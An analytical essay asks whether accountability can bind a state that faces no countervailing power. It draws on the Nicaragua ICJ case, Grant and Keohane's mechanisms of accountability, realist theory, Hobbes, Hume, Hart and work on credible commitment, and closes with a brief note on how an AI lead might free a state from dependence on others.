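# Whether accountability can bind a state that faces no countervailing power

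## What accountability, restraint and countervailing power mean

Accountability is a relationship in which others are entitled to hold an actor to standards, judge its conduct and impose sanctions if it falls short. In a democracy, voters can remove a government and courts can rule against it. Accountability between states is much weaker, and scholars disagree about whether it can exist at all for a state so strong that no rival, market or coalition can punish it. Outsiders, meaning the non-citizens and other states that a state's actions affect, have the most at stake but no vote there.

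Nicaragua was in that position in the 1980s. In early 1984, people paid by a US government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The United States gave international shipping no official warning, and the explosions injured people and damaged property. Nicaragua sued. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the mining breached customary international law, the rules that come from what states do in the belief that law requires it. The court also found that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation.

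The United States had announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case, and it stayed away when the proceedings turned to the amount owed, according to the International Court of Justice's overview of *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. In October 1986 it vetoed a Security Council draft that called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. United Nations records put the vote at eleven to one, with three abstentions. The UN General Assembly, in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), backed immediate compliance by 94 votes to 3 but could not enforce it. Nicaragua's claim to reparation was still pending when it dropped the case in September 1991, a step the United States welcomed, as the International Court of Justice's 1991 communiqué records. *Discontinuance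 by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017) reports that Nicaragua's letter to the court cited agreements with the United States on developing the Nicaraguan economy.

A court with jurisdiction had judged a state by recognized rules and found against it, but nobody could make that state pay. Leverage over a state is the ability to withhold something it needs or to inflict harm on it. Nicaragua had very little leverage over the United States, which, to judge by that letter, had a good deal over Nicaragua.

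### What counts as accountability

The rest of the argument depends on the definition of accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005). An account-holder, the person or body entitled to judge and sanction a power-wielder, needs standards to judge by, information about what the power-wielder did, and the means to impose a sanction. A sanction can be any penalty, including loss of office, trade or reputation. Information and sanctions are not enough without general recognition that the standards are legitimate and that this particular account-holder has the authority to apply them.

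That requirement separates accountability from coercion. In a draft of the same article, Grant and Keohane (2004) discuss the fall of Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president who, according to substantial evidence, had ordered large-scale ethnic cleansing. NATO went to war in 1999 and forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo. The defeat made Milošević unpopular, and he fell from power after losing an election and trying to claim victory by fraud. The United States then put heavy pressure on the new Serbian government to hand him over, and in 2001 he appeared in court in The Hague. Grant and Keohane count the election and the trial as accountability. They count the war and the pressure as coercion, however good the cause, because in both a state was using or threatening force to punish an adversary or get its way.

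The history does not fit this classification neatly. Without American pressure, Milošević might never have reached the courtroom, so legal accountability in this case depended on American power. Nobody had comparable power to use against American officials.

Constraint is broader than accountability and covers anything that limits what a state does, whether or not anyone has a right to impose it. Much of what limits states involves no such right. The great powers of nineteenth-century Europe feared one another's armies and bargained over tariffs, but Grant and Keohane deny that either made them accountable, because an army confers no right to judge and the states bargaining over tariffs had taken on no prior obligations in multilateral institutions. Those states faced countervailing power, the ability of other actors to penalize a state for its conduct or to stop it. They maintained it by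 balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to offset a stronger state.

The definition also excludes checks and balances. A US president's veto blocks a bill by withholding cooperation that the bill needs. In an impeachment, Congress judges what an official has already done and can impose a penalty. Only impeachment is accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, because accountability always works after the fact, though the prospect of it may deter people beforehand. Checks have no built-in tendency to favour the weak. The American vote in the Security Council in October 1986 was a check, and it shielded the stronger party from its account-holders.

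Restraint is a state's choice not to use power it has. Outsiders may live well under a restrained great power, but republican political theorists would still call their position domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, even if it is used kindly. In their view, the outsiders are dominated because the powerful state can abandon its restraint whenever it chooses.

Grant and Keohane find two answers in democratic theory to the question of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. On the delegation model, it is the people who entrusted them with power. On the participation model, it is the people affected by how that power is used. Citizens of a democracy qualify on both counts, so the difference seldom matters at home. Foreigners never entrusted the United States with power, so their claim has to rest on being affected. That test is too broad by itself, because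 it would entitle anyone who buys gasoline to a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, makes a related distinction between internal accountability, owed to those who delegated the power, and external accountability, owed to those who feel its effects. Keohane observes that people outside the United States care less about how far American voters limit a president than about how far the rest of the world can.

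### Which mechanisms reach a powerful state

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability that operate in world politics:

- hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates, as the UN Secretary-General can discipline staff
- supervisory: states oversee bodies such as the World Bank through their executive boards
- fiscal: funders cut off money, as when states withhold UN dues
- legal: courts penalize officials or agencies, the International Criminal Court being the example
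- market: investors and consumers refuse their capital or their custom
- peer: counterpart organizations stop cooperating
- public reputational: other actors and the wider public think less of the power-wielder, which costs it prestige and the ability to shape what others want

Most of the list does not apply to a very powerful democracy. Poor countries that live on foreign aid answer to their funders and often to the International Monetary Fund. The United States has no funder, no supervising board and no superior, and the legal structure above it is weak. Grant and Keohane conclude that peer and reputational accountability are the only external kinds such a state consistently faces. In 2005 they named one major exception, the World Trade Organization, to which even powerful states had delegated some authority to rule on their conduct. They also write that large states do not depend on markets,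 which looks too strong. A year later Keohane wrote that financial markets can hold governments to account by raising the cost of their debt.

Grant and Keohane test the two surviving mechanisms against the Iraq war. In the winter and spring of 2003, France, Germany and Russia opposed the American plan to invade. They tried to restrain the United States by denying that the attack was legitimate, without arming against it or threatening it, which Grant and Keohane call soft balancing. The United States invaded anyway, partly because governments did not agree firmly enough on what made a war legitimate to have a settled standard to hold it to. The United States also had the material resources to act, including force, and its government had enough legitimacy at home that foreign criticism did not turn the public against it. Grant and Keohane conclude that a state with both advantages may be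 largely immune from sanctions.

"Largely" allows for exceptions, and Keohane argues that concern for reputation can provide one. He concedes that extremely powerful states seem "virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it", but says no intelligent leader throws a reputation away lightly. He cites American conduct after the invasion: Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice's trip to Europe to repair relations, closer cooperation over North Korea and Iran, and Washington's agreement that the International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction over crimes in Sudan.

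Later events have weakened the last item. In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions against the whole International Criminal Court. *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (AFP, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio promising to dismantle it "piece by piece". *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the measures take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. The United States, which is not a member, objects that the court claims jurisdiction over anyone who commits war crimes on a member's territory, including Americans. The court's 125 member states have no concrete plan to amend its statute, but several of their diplomats told van den Berg in private that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified. In this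 case the power-wielder is sanctioning the account-holder, and some of the account-holder's backers are considering concessions. Washington may well be damaging its reputation, but if so, the damage has not deterred it so far.

Anyone who demands accountability for a particular act faces the same difficulty. Human Rights Watch, in *United States* (2026), counted 227 people killed in the first year of American military strikes on vessels in the Caribbean and the Pacific. It called the campaign unlawful and said US officials should answer for the deaths, but it is hard to name a foreign body that could make them do so.

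### Three senses of "bind"

Whether accountability can bind a powerful state depends a good deal on what "bind" means. It can mean that the state has an obligation, that it has a motive to comply that outweighs its reasons not to, or that it is unable to do otherwise.

The 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States bound the United States in law. The duty to make reparation existed whether or not the United States paid, just as a treaty remains binding after a state breaks it. But the United States lacked a sufficient motive to pay, since it evidently preferred the consequences of refusing, and nothing made refusal impossible. A lawyer who says that the judgment bound the United States and a diplomat who says that it did not could agree on every fact of the case and differ only in what they mean by "bound."

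A state is usually unable to act because it needs someone else's cooperation and is refused, and only rarely because of a physical limit. For example, a government cannot fight a distant war if it needs bases in an allied country and the ally refuses. This inability comes from the ally's leverage, and it disappears if the state finds a way to do without the ally.

Realists can accept that states have obligations. Kenneth Waltz, for example, held that unbalanced power is a danger whoever wields it. Realists claim that a dominant state will hold back only where opposing power gives it a reason to or leaves it no choice. A dominant state is one so much stronger than the rest that no likely coalition can check it, so by definition nobody has enough power to do either. On the view that accountability needs account-holders able to impose sanctions, a state must have both an obligation and a motive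 to meet it, and the motive must come from those with a recognized right to judge the state. Fear of a rival's navy could therefore restrain a state in the way realists describe without making it accountable, because the rival has no such right.

The replies to these two views also rely on different senses. If a state's leaders have internalized a norm, the obligation itself is their motive, and nobody has to threaten them. Domestic institutions can create a motive, when leaders fear losing office, and also an inability, when a court or legislature blocks them. Long-run self-interest provides only a motive. A state that tries to bind itself before it becomes dominant needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the state's interest or breaking it will be impossible. That motive or inability has to last after the balance of power has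 shifted.

Evidence that powerful states often behave well is evidence of restraint. To show accountability, it would also have to show that outsiders, or someone acting for them, affect what the state does. Suppose that conscience or self-interest stops a dominant state from mining its neighbours' harbours. The neighbours are safer, which is surely what they care about most. But they are not holding the state to account, because they have no standing to judge it and no sanction to impose, and they have no remedy if the motive fades.

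The fully unchecked state is a limiting case. No state is in that position as of December 2026, and the United States was not in it in 1986, when it faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, or in 2003. In both years it escaped punishment on a particular matter but still needed other countries for many other things. A fully unchecked state would not have those needs, which raises the question of what would still protect outsiders.

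AI has revived interest in the question because a large enough lead in it might free a state from needs that past great powers could not escape. A state whose machines did most of its research, production and fighting would depend less on foreign markets and allies, and perhaps less on its own workers and soldiers. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all other states and stay dominant indefinitely. Earlier dominant powers could expect to decline, which gave them a reason to care how others would treat them afterwards, but a state that expected to stay dominant permanently would lack that reason.

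## The realist view that only opposing power restrains a dominant state

In 416 BC Athens, the strongest naval power in Greece, sent an expedition against Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides presented the talks as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself. In it, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, saying that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians answer that Athens may one day need mercy itself, and that Sparta will help them. Sparta sent no help, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

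The Athenian envoys say that people rule wherever they can, that Athens did not invent this law, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. Modern realists mostly keep the conclusion but drop the appeal to human nature. Structural realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz was the most influential, explain what states do by the distribution of power among them and the absence of any government over them.

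### Why good intentions are not enough

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), applied this theory to the world after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. No authority stands above states, so each must look after itself, and none can be sure that its friends will remain friendly. Among rough equals, this insecurity restrains states somewhat, because a state that ignores its rivals suffers for it. The United States and the Soviet Union constrained each other in this way, and the steady Soviet threat kept American policy steady.

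A state without serious threats loses that discipline. Its policy becomes "sporadic and self-willed", and its internal impulses prevail, "whether fueled by liberal or by other urges." Waltz's example is the war in Bosnia. The United States did little about it until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. Bosnians had needed help just as badly before, but on Waltz's account the United States acted when it did because of pressure at home and to keep its leading position in Europe.

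Waltz accepts that states obey most international law most of the time, but says that strong states "bend or break laws when they choose to". He also thinks international institutions survive only while they suit strong states. Liberals such as John Ikenberry dispute this.

Waltz's argument applies even when the dominant state has good motives. He accepts that the United States means well and sees itself as serving peace and justice. But the powerful define peace and justice to their own liking, and people abroad who define them differently cannot make their definitions count. He points out that Americans have distrusted unchecked power at home since the founding of the republic, and asks why it should be any safer between countries. Weaker states will worry even about a dominant state that behaves with moderation now, because it may behave differently later.

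Christopher Layne, another realist, argues in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that "in international politics there are no benevolent hegemons" (a hegemon is a state that dominates all the rest). A dominant state's good intentions do little to reassure other governments, because they would have nobody to turn to if they misjudged it. They therefore have to go by what it could do. When there are several great powers, a government that misjudges one can still turn to the others for help.

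### The evidence from NATO and Central America

Waltz expected NATO to decline after the Cold War, since it had lost the enemy it existed to oppose. Instead it took in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. He explains this largely by American domestic politics. President Clinton needed to look effective while his Bosnia policy was in trouble, and did not want to hand the Republicans an issue in the 1994 congressional elections. He promoted enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of East European descent, and arms makers lobbied for it in the hope of new customers. Clinton and his advisers also wanted to support young democracies. Waltz thought the policy would weaken Russian liberals and push Russia towards China, and that only an overwhelmingly powerful country could safely pursue it.

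NATO's expansion is fairly good evidence that nobody could stop the United States, because the alliance grew despite Russia's objections. It is weaker evidence of how a dominant state treats outsiders, because some of them got what they wanted. Waltz himself reports that Polish and Czech leaders had been clamouring to join. He also excuses his failed forecast too easily. He says that realists had underestimated "America's folly", but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can blame any surprise on folly. He also suggested that trouble in the Balkans might halt expansion, but by 2024 NATO had thirteen more members than when he wrote.

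Waltz writes that American conduct in Central America over the past century "provides little evidence of self-restraint in the absence of countervailing power." His examples of lawbreaking include the mining of Nicaragua's harbours and the invasion of Panama. American forces invaded Panama in December 1989, overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and then took him to Florida to stand trial on drug charges. The UN General Assembly voted 75 to 20 to deplore the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

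Waltz misdescribes a third case, the Dominican Republic. He says that the United States toppled its elected president, Juan Bosch, by sending 23,000 troops, but Dominican officers overthrew Bosch in September 1963. American troops landed in April 1965, after a revolt to restore him had broken out, and kept the rebels from winning. The correction does little to weaken Waltz's argument, because the United States still used its army to help settle who would govern a small neighbour. It did so although it had signed the charter of the Organization of American States, which forbids such intervention.

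The dates fit his argument less well. The Dominican and Nicaraguan interventions took place while the United States faced a nuclear-armed superpower, and the invasion of Panama came just as the Cold War was ending. Countervailing power was missing only within the region. The rivalry even helped to cause the interventions. President Johnson justified the Dominican landing by saying that the Americas would not permit another communist government in the hemisphere. Cuba, the communist government he had in mind, had a Soviet protector. To end the missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade the island if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and no invasion came during the rest of the Cold War. Opposing power protected Cuba, but the fear of a second Cuba endangered other small states.

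Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) compares how much time great powers spent in wars between states under different distributions of power. They spent 18 per cent of years in such wars from 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, and 16 per cent from 1946 to 1989, when there were two. The figure rose to 59 per cent from 1990 to 2011, when the United States had no equal.

Monteiro argues that a weak state at odds with the only great power has no other great power to protect it. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." In Monteiro's account, a state in this position is unsure what the great power intends, so it arms itself, with nuclear weapons if possible, and the great power may attack first to prevent that.

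The 59 per cent comes from a single state over 22 years. Thirteen of those were years of war, and eleven of the thirteen fall in the period of the Afghan and Iraq wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The earlier figure of 16 per cent is an average of the two superpowers. The United States was fighting in Korea or Vietnam in about thirteen of the 44 Cold War years, or 30 per cent, and the Soviet Union was at war in far fewer. The share of years the United States spent at war therefore roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than the jump from 16 to 59 per cent suggests.

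Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, debated the book in which Monteiro developed this theory. Michael Beckley objected that both superpowers had routinely clashed with weak states during the Cold War, and that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. He also argued that a sole great power has less reason to fight weak states. When two great powers compete, a quarrel anywhere can affect their contest, but when there is only one, small states mostly pose minor problems. A dominant state is probably both freer to attack and less in need of attacking. Which matters more depends on what the state wants, and structural realists leave that question to others.

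### Whether other states will restore the balance

Waltz does not expect unchecked power to last. He argues that dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too much abroad, and that their strength frightens other states into balancing against them. He points to the coalitions that formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. His theory does not predict when a new balance will form, but in 2000 he thought one was already emerging in Asia, around China and Japan.

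By 2006 Layne conceded that he and Waltz had been wrong to predict a quick return of balancing. They had overlooked how many states had reasons both to side with the United States and to oppose it. Domestic problems limited what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. Opposing a state that was already dominant also proved harder than stopping one that was still rising.

Layne still expected balancing to return, and he thought a mild form of it had been going on for decades. He calls it leash-slipping: a state builds up its forces so that it can act without the dominant state's permission, even though it does not fear an attack. Clement Attlee, who was prime minister when Britain decided to build an atomic bomb, later explained the decision by saying of the Americans, "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands." Charles de Gaulle built a French nuclear force despite heavy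 American pressure. These cases suggest that even close allies hedge against a friendly power. But they changed the balance very little. Layne himself says Britain lacked the strength to become the independent third force it hoped to be.

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance would be durable and peaceful. In a later essay that Layne quotes, he proposed that there is "a threshold concentration of power" beyond which forming a counterweight becomes too great a burden for other states.

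*American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002) describes the obstacles to balancing against the United States, which was about to spend more on defence than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined, at a cost of only 3.5 per cent of its national income. A single challenger would need years to catch up, and long before it did, it would alarm its own neighbours, who would start balancing against it instead. A coalition would have to coordinate several governments while a single powerful one watched, and its members would have to give up the benefits of American friendship. The coalitions that realists cite stopped states that were still rising. Brooks and Wohlforth know of no case in which lesser powers combined to bring down a state that was already dominant.

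On this view, every other state might prefer a balanced world and still refuse to be the first to oppose the dominant state, because the first to do so would attract its attention before finding any partners. The larger the dominant state's lead, the lower the odds of success and the heavier the likely penalty for trying.

If Waltz is right about how unchecked states behave, and Brooks and Wohlforth are right about the threshold, outsiders would face a capricious power with no prospect of relief. They would also be worse off than before the threshold, because the expectation of balancing can restrain a state even while no coalition exists. A government that thinks bad behaviour will unite others against it has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it knows they cannot unite.

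Brooks and Wohlforth accept much of this. They write that powerful states have held back in the past mainly because their strength was limited and they feared overextension and balancing. In their view, the United States "cannot be scared into meekness" by warnings about these dangers. They still recommend magnanimity because they think it would benefit the country in the long run, but they describe it as a choice.

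A state could be too strong to balance and also behave as Waltz describes, though none of these scholars holds this combined view. Waltz does not believe that any lead puts a state permanently beyond balancing. Wohlforth thinks American dominance prevents the great-power rivalries behind the worst wars in history, which would greatly benefit outsiders.

Events have not settled the matter. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth expected no serious Chinese challenge for decades, and in a 2008 book, quoted in Simms (2011), *Introduction*, they still held that counterbalancing would "long remain prohibitively costly for the other major powers". China's rise since then looks more like the return to a balance of power that Waltz predicted, although he also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, and a quarter of a century later it had not. The Cato Institute notes that scholars have counted states as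 great powers even when they were far weaker than the leader, as Austria-Hungary was, and by that standard China clearly qualifies. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that the pursuit of primacy is uniting the adversaries of the United States.

The threshold may not exist, or the United States may never have been far enough ahead to cross it. A much larger lead, perhaps one built on AI, would be a harder test of Waltz's confidence that a balance of power will return.

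### Restraint that realists do not predict

If only opposing power restrained a dominant state, its conduct should change only when the balance of power does. American policy has changed much more often. The United States withdrew its marines from Nicaragua in 1933 and from Haiti in 1934. Guerrillas had made the Nicaraguan occupation hard to sustain, but no rival power had forced either withdrawal. When Mexico seized the property of American oil companies in 1938, President Roosevelt negotiated over compensation and sent no troops. A realist can reply that by then Roosevelt wanted friendly neighbours in case of war with Germany. That can explain his response to Mexico but hardly the withdrawals, the first of which came before Hitler took office. A generation later, the United States was intervening in the region again.

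The years after 2001 are a better test because the distribution of power barely changed. By Monteiro's account, the United States spent the 1990s mostly defending existing arrangements. Between 2001 and 2005 it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, while still defending the status quo in Europe and East Asia and staying largely out of Africa. In the journal issue that Simms introduced, Jeffrey Legro adds that the Bush administration largely returned to its predecessors' approach from 2005. Legro concludes that nobody can tell how a dominant state will act without knowing its purposes as well as its power.

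Waltz wrote that structures "shape and shove" states but do not determine what they do, and the strongest state can decide for itself whether to go along with the pressure. This qualification protects his theory but makes it least useful for explaining the dominant state. If a state's internal impulses prevail when no other power opposes it, its conduct depends heavily on what those impulses are, and some of them may be decent.

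Realists therefore have good grounds for a weaker claim than the Athenian one. Without opposing power, restraint depends on the dominant state itself, and nobody else can count on it. Paul Sharp, whom Layne quotes, says that all great powers are capable of some self-restraint but "are tempted not to", and that countervailing power makes the choice easier. This is still a serious problem for outsiders, and answering it requires showing that something in the dominant state's character, institutions or interests makes its restraint dependable.

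Opposing power is a poor substitute for accountability. It works by coercion, and when one state breaks a treaty, the injured state has to enforce its own rights, if it can. Grant and Keohane add that the threat of coercion only weakly restrains powerful actors, and that no general rules govern its use. Rivals step in when it suits their own interests. When Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956, the United States, the only country strong enough to oppose them, did not intervene.

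A balance of power can also leave allies less free. Erik Voeten, writing in the same journal issue as Legro, contrasts two German chancellors. Helmut Kohl accepted American missiles in the early 1980s, when West Germany needed protection from the Soviet Union, although most West Germans wanted to postpone them. Gerhard Schröder faced no such threat, so he was freer to oppose the Iraq war.

Melos had the kind of protection that realists recommend, since Athens in 416 BC had a rival of comparable strength in Sparta, but this did not save the island. Sparta won the war twelve years later, and its commander Lysander returned the surviving Melians to their home. Sparta had fought for its own reasons, though, and the Melians had never had any way to make it defend them.

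## The view that accountability requires someone able to impose sanctions

If a dominant state treated every weaker country fairly for a hundred years, realists would have to explain why. Its conduct would not contradict the view that accountability requires sanctions, because that view is about what accountability is. The state would still be unaccountable on this view, since its good conduct would not give anyone the power to penalize bad conduct.

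Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, calls it a truism that those who hold a power-wielder to account must have some influence over it, because the definition of accountability includes sanctions. He gives the example of Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, though a member who demanded an account from him "would have had a short life expectancy."

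A truism settles little by itself, because anyone who prefers a different definition can ignore it. Keohane's requirement is also easy to meet, since the sanction need not change the power-wielder's behaviour. Justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life, face no voters and cannot have their pay cut, yet he thinks a devastating critique of a justice's opinion may be a sanction. By this standard almost every organized group is accountable to some extent, and a dominant state would be too if its leaders minded what foreigners thought of them. The view therefore rules out accountability entirely only for a state that others can neither hurt nor shame.

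### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on unequal power

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, argued that a sovereign, meaning whoever makes a country's laws, is not subject to them. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Promises work the same way, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. A man who promises himself that he will give up smoking can therefore release himself at any time.

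This argument applies to a dominant state's own laws protecting foreigners, which it can repeal. It does not apply to treaties, because only the other party can release a state from its obligations under them. Hobbes has a separate argument that covers treaties. He says that where there is no common government, justice and gratitude are only "qualities that dispose men to peace". They become laws when a sovereign power commands them and punishes those who disobey. States have no sovereign above them, so a dominant state has a moral reason to keep the treaties it signs, but no one can force it to.

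Even Hobbes leaves the sovereign with some obligations. He thinks a sovereign cannot wrong a subject, because each subject has authorized everything the sovereign does. But he adds that the sovereign, as a subject of God, must obey the laws of nature, though no human can hold the sovereign to account for breaking them. Foreigners have authorized nothing, but Hobbes does not think this gives them better grounds for complaint than subjects have. Later in *Leviathan* he says that harming an innocent foreigner for the good of the commonwealth breaks no law of nature, unless it violates an earlier agreement.

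The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak ever to resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would not be under any "restraint of justice" towards them. The creatures could own nothing, would keep what they had only by permission, and would have no protection except human kindness.

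Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice exists only because it is useful. Rules about property and promises help people who are somewhat selfish, face scarcity, and can gain from one another's restraint. If one side can take what it wants without fearing the other, the rules are useless to it, and Hume thinks they then no longer bind it.

He then turns to a real case. The superiority of Europeans over the people he calls Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", he writes, and Europeans threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity." The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong about how large the gap was. But the case also undermines his assurance that humanity would protect the imaginary creatures whom justice did not cover, since humanity did not restrain the Europeans.

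Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the weak creatures Hume imagines can obey, give up possessions and resent their low status. Hume seems to assume that the rules of justice will not cover them because they took no part in making those rules, but this does not follow. Laws against murder protect infants, who took no part in making them. The strong can extend their rules to the weak, and Hume's argument shows only that they may gain nothing by doing so.

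Hume also thought that societies came to apply their rules of justice more widely as they began to deal with one another for mutual advantage. By the same reasoning, a state that no longer needed to deal with anyone might start to apply its rules more narrowly.

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) starts from the fact that people are roughly equal in strength. Nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept rules of mutual restraint. Some people will still try to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them, so a legal system needs sanctions. Sanctions assure people who obey willingly that cheats will not take advantage of them. Hart does not think fear of punishment is the normal motive for obeying.

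Hart argues that if some people were vastly stronger than the others, sanctions against them would fail, and attempting them would be at least as dangerous as the offences. The weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. He thinks states are a good example. For centuries their inequality made organized sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He wondered whether nuclear weapons, once every state could have them, would make states more equal in strength. So far only a few states have them, and nothing like a criminal law between states has followed.

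In Hart's account, sanctions assure those who keep the rules that others will keep them too. Weak states need this assurance because a state that cheats could ruin them. A dominant state needs much less of it, so it is the state best able to obey voluntarily, without any guarantee that others will, even though nobody can force it to obey.

Hart sees good reason to use the term "international law" for a system without central sanctions. In his account, law still exists between unequal states, although their inequality leaves it without enforcement.

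### The commitment problem

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying bargains. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost and enforce their contracts will agree on the most valuable arrangement, regardless of who held the rights at the start. If this were true of politics, rulers and subjects would agree on the best policy and share the gains, so it would not much matter who had power. Daron Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that the theorem fails in politics because the state normally enforces contracts, and nobody can enforce a promise made by the party that controls the state.

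A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A dominant state could seize its neighbour's mines, which are worth 10 to the state and 30 to the neighbour. If the neighbour paid 15 to be left alone, both would gain, because the state would have 15 instead of 10 and the neighbour would have 15 instead of nothing. But the state could take the payment and then seize the mines anyway, ending up with 25. The neighbour foresees this and offers nothing, so the state seizes the mines and gets 10. It would have been 5 better off if it could have made a promise the neighbour believed.

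Paying in instalments would help only while the state valued the future payments more than the mines, so whether this worked would depend on the state's long-run self-interest.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, found that groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when some players had more ways than others, and when using them meant redistributing political power. The experiment supports the theory that commitment is valuable. But in a laboratory the experimenter can enforce commitments, and a dominant state faces nobody who can do so.

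Seventeenth-century England is the classic case of a government that became able to commit itself. In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then received no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

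North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that concern for reputation could not reliably stop kings from defaulting, because a king fighting a war for survival cares little whether anyone will lend to him in ten years. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan or raise new taxes, and it could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against it. In return, Parliament voted enough revenue to remove much of the temptation to default. The Crown also knew it could be overthrown, because its opponents had dethroned two kings in forty years. Lenders evidently believed the new promises, since government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

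The limits on the Crown made it more accountable to wealthy people in England, but the French had little reason to welcome the change. It also made the Crown stronger, because William could now afford a major war against France with those people's money.

Hobbes might have objected that Parliament had become the new sovereign and was now bound only to itself. North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not behave as the kings had partly because the settlement divided power. The Crown, Parliament and the courts could each obstruct the others, so none could cancel the state's promises alone. But Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that multiple vetoes make promises more credible only under some structures of partisan interest. A veto protects lenders if the people who hold it want the lenders repaid. Outsiders hold no veto in a foreign state, so they need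 someone inside it to use one for them.

The threat to remove the king also depended on military force. North and Weingast say that the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. James II had one in 1688, but he fell after William landed with a Dutch army and some of James's own officers deserted. So in the standard example of a government that learned to keep its promises, a foreign invasion helped create the threat that made those promises credible. No foreign army could threaten a dominant state in this way, so such a state would have to accept limits before it became dominant or impose them on itself.

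### Accountability without a threat

The philosopher Stephen Darwall does not think that accountability requires a threat. In *Bipolar Obligation* he argues that one person has an obligation to another if and only if the other has the authority to make demands of the first and hold them personally accountable. This authority is a right, and a weak person can have it as fully as a strong one. A gunman can make people hand over their money but has no right to it. A victim who cannot punish anyone can still blame the wrongdoer, which is itself a way of demanding an answer.

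If Darwall is right, Hume's creatures could be victims of injustice. Their resentment may be justified even though their masters never feel its effects. That seems more plausible than Hume's view that their weakness leaves them with no claim to justice.

It also matters in practice whether a state pays because it accepts a claim or because it chooses to be generous. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability.

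On Darwall's account, outsiders would still have a right to demand an answer from a dominant state. He does not show that they would get one, and without some influence over the state they could not hold it to account in Keohane's sense. A state indifferent to blame could admit that their complaint was justified and still do nothing.

Another reply is that trust can replace sanctions. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues in *A Contingency Theory of Accountability* (2014) that sanctions suit cases where people have good reason for distrust. Where they can choose someone who already shares their aims, they can rely mostly on that person to explain and justify his or her actions. Close monitoring may even weaken that person's good motives. Keohane accepts that constitutions deliberately leave some officials unaccountable for certain tasks. When the US Supreme Court strikes down a law,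 he says, it acts as a trustee of the public good and not as the public's agent.

This works much better within a country than between a dominant state and outsiders. Voters choose a representative whose aims they share and can choose another next time. Presidents and senators choose judges. Outsiders have no say in who governs a dominant state, and if they trust it, that may be because they have no alternative. Its leaders might explain themselves to foreigners as a courtesy, but could stop whenever the questions became awkward.

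The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro reply that enforcement does not need police or soldiers. In *Outcasting* (2011) they describe how a community can enforce its law by shutting violators out of the benefits of cooperation. The World Trade Organization works this way. If a member loses a case and does not comply, the organization can allow the winner to withdraw trade concessions from that member.

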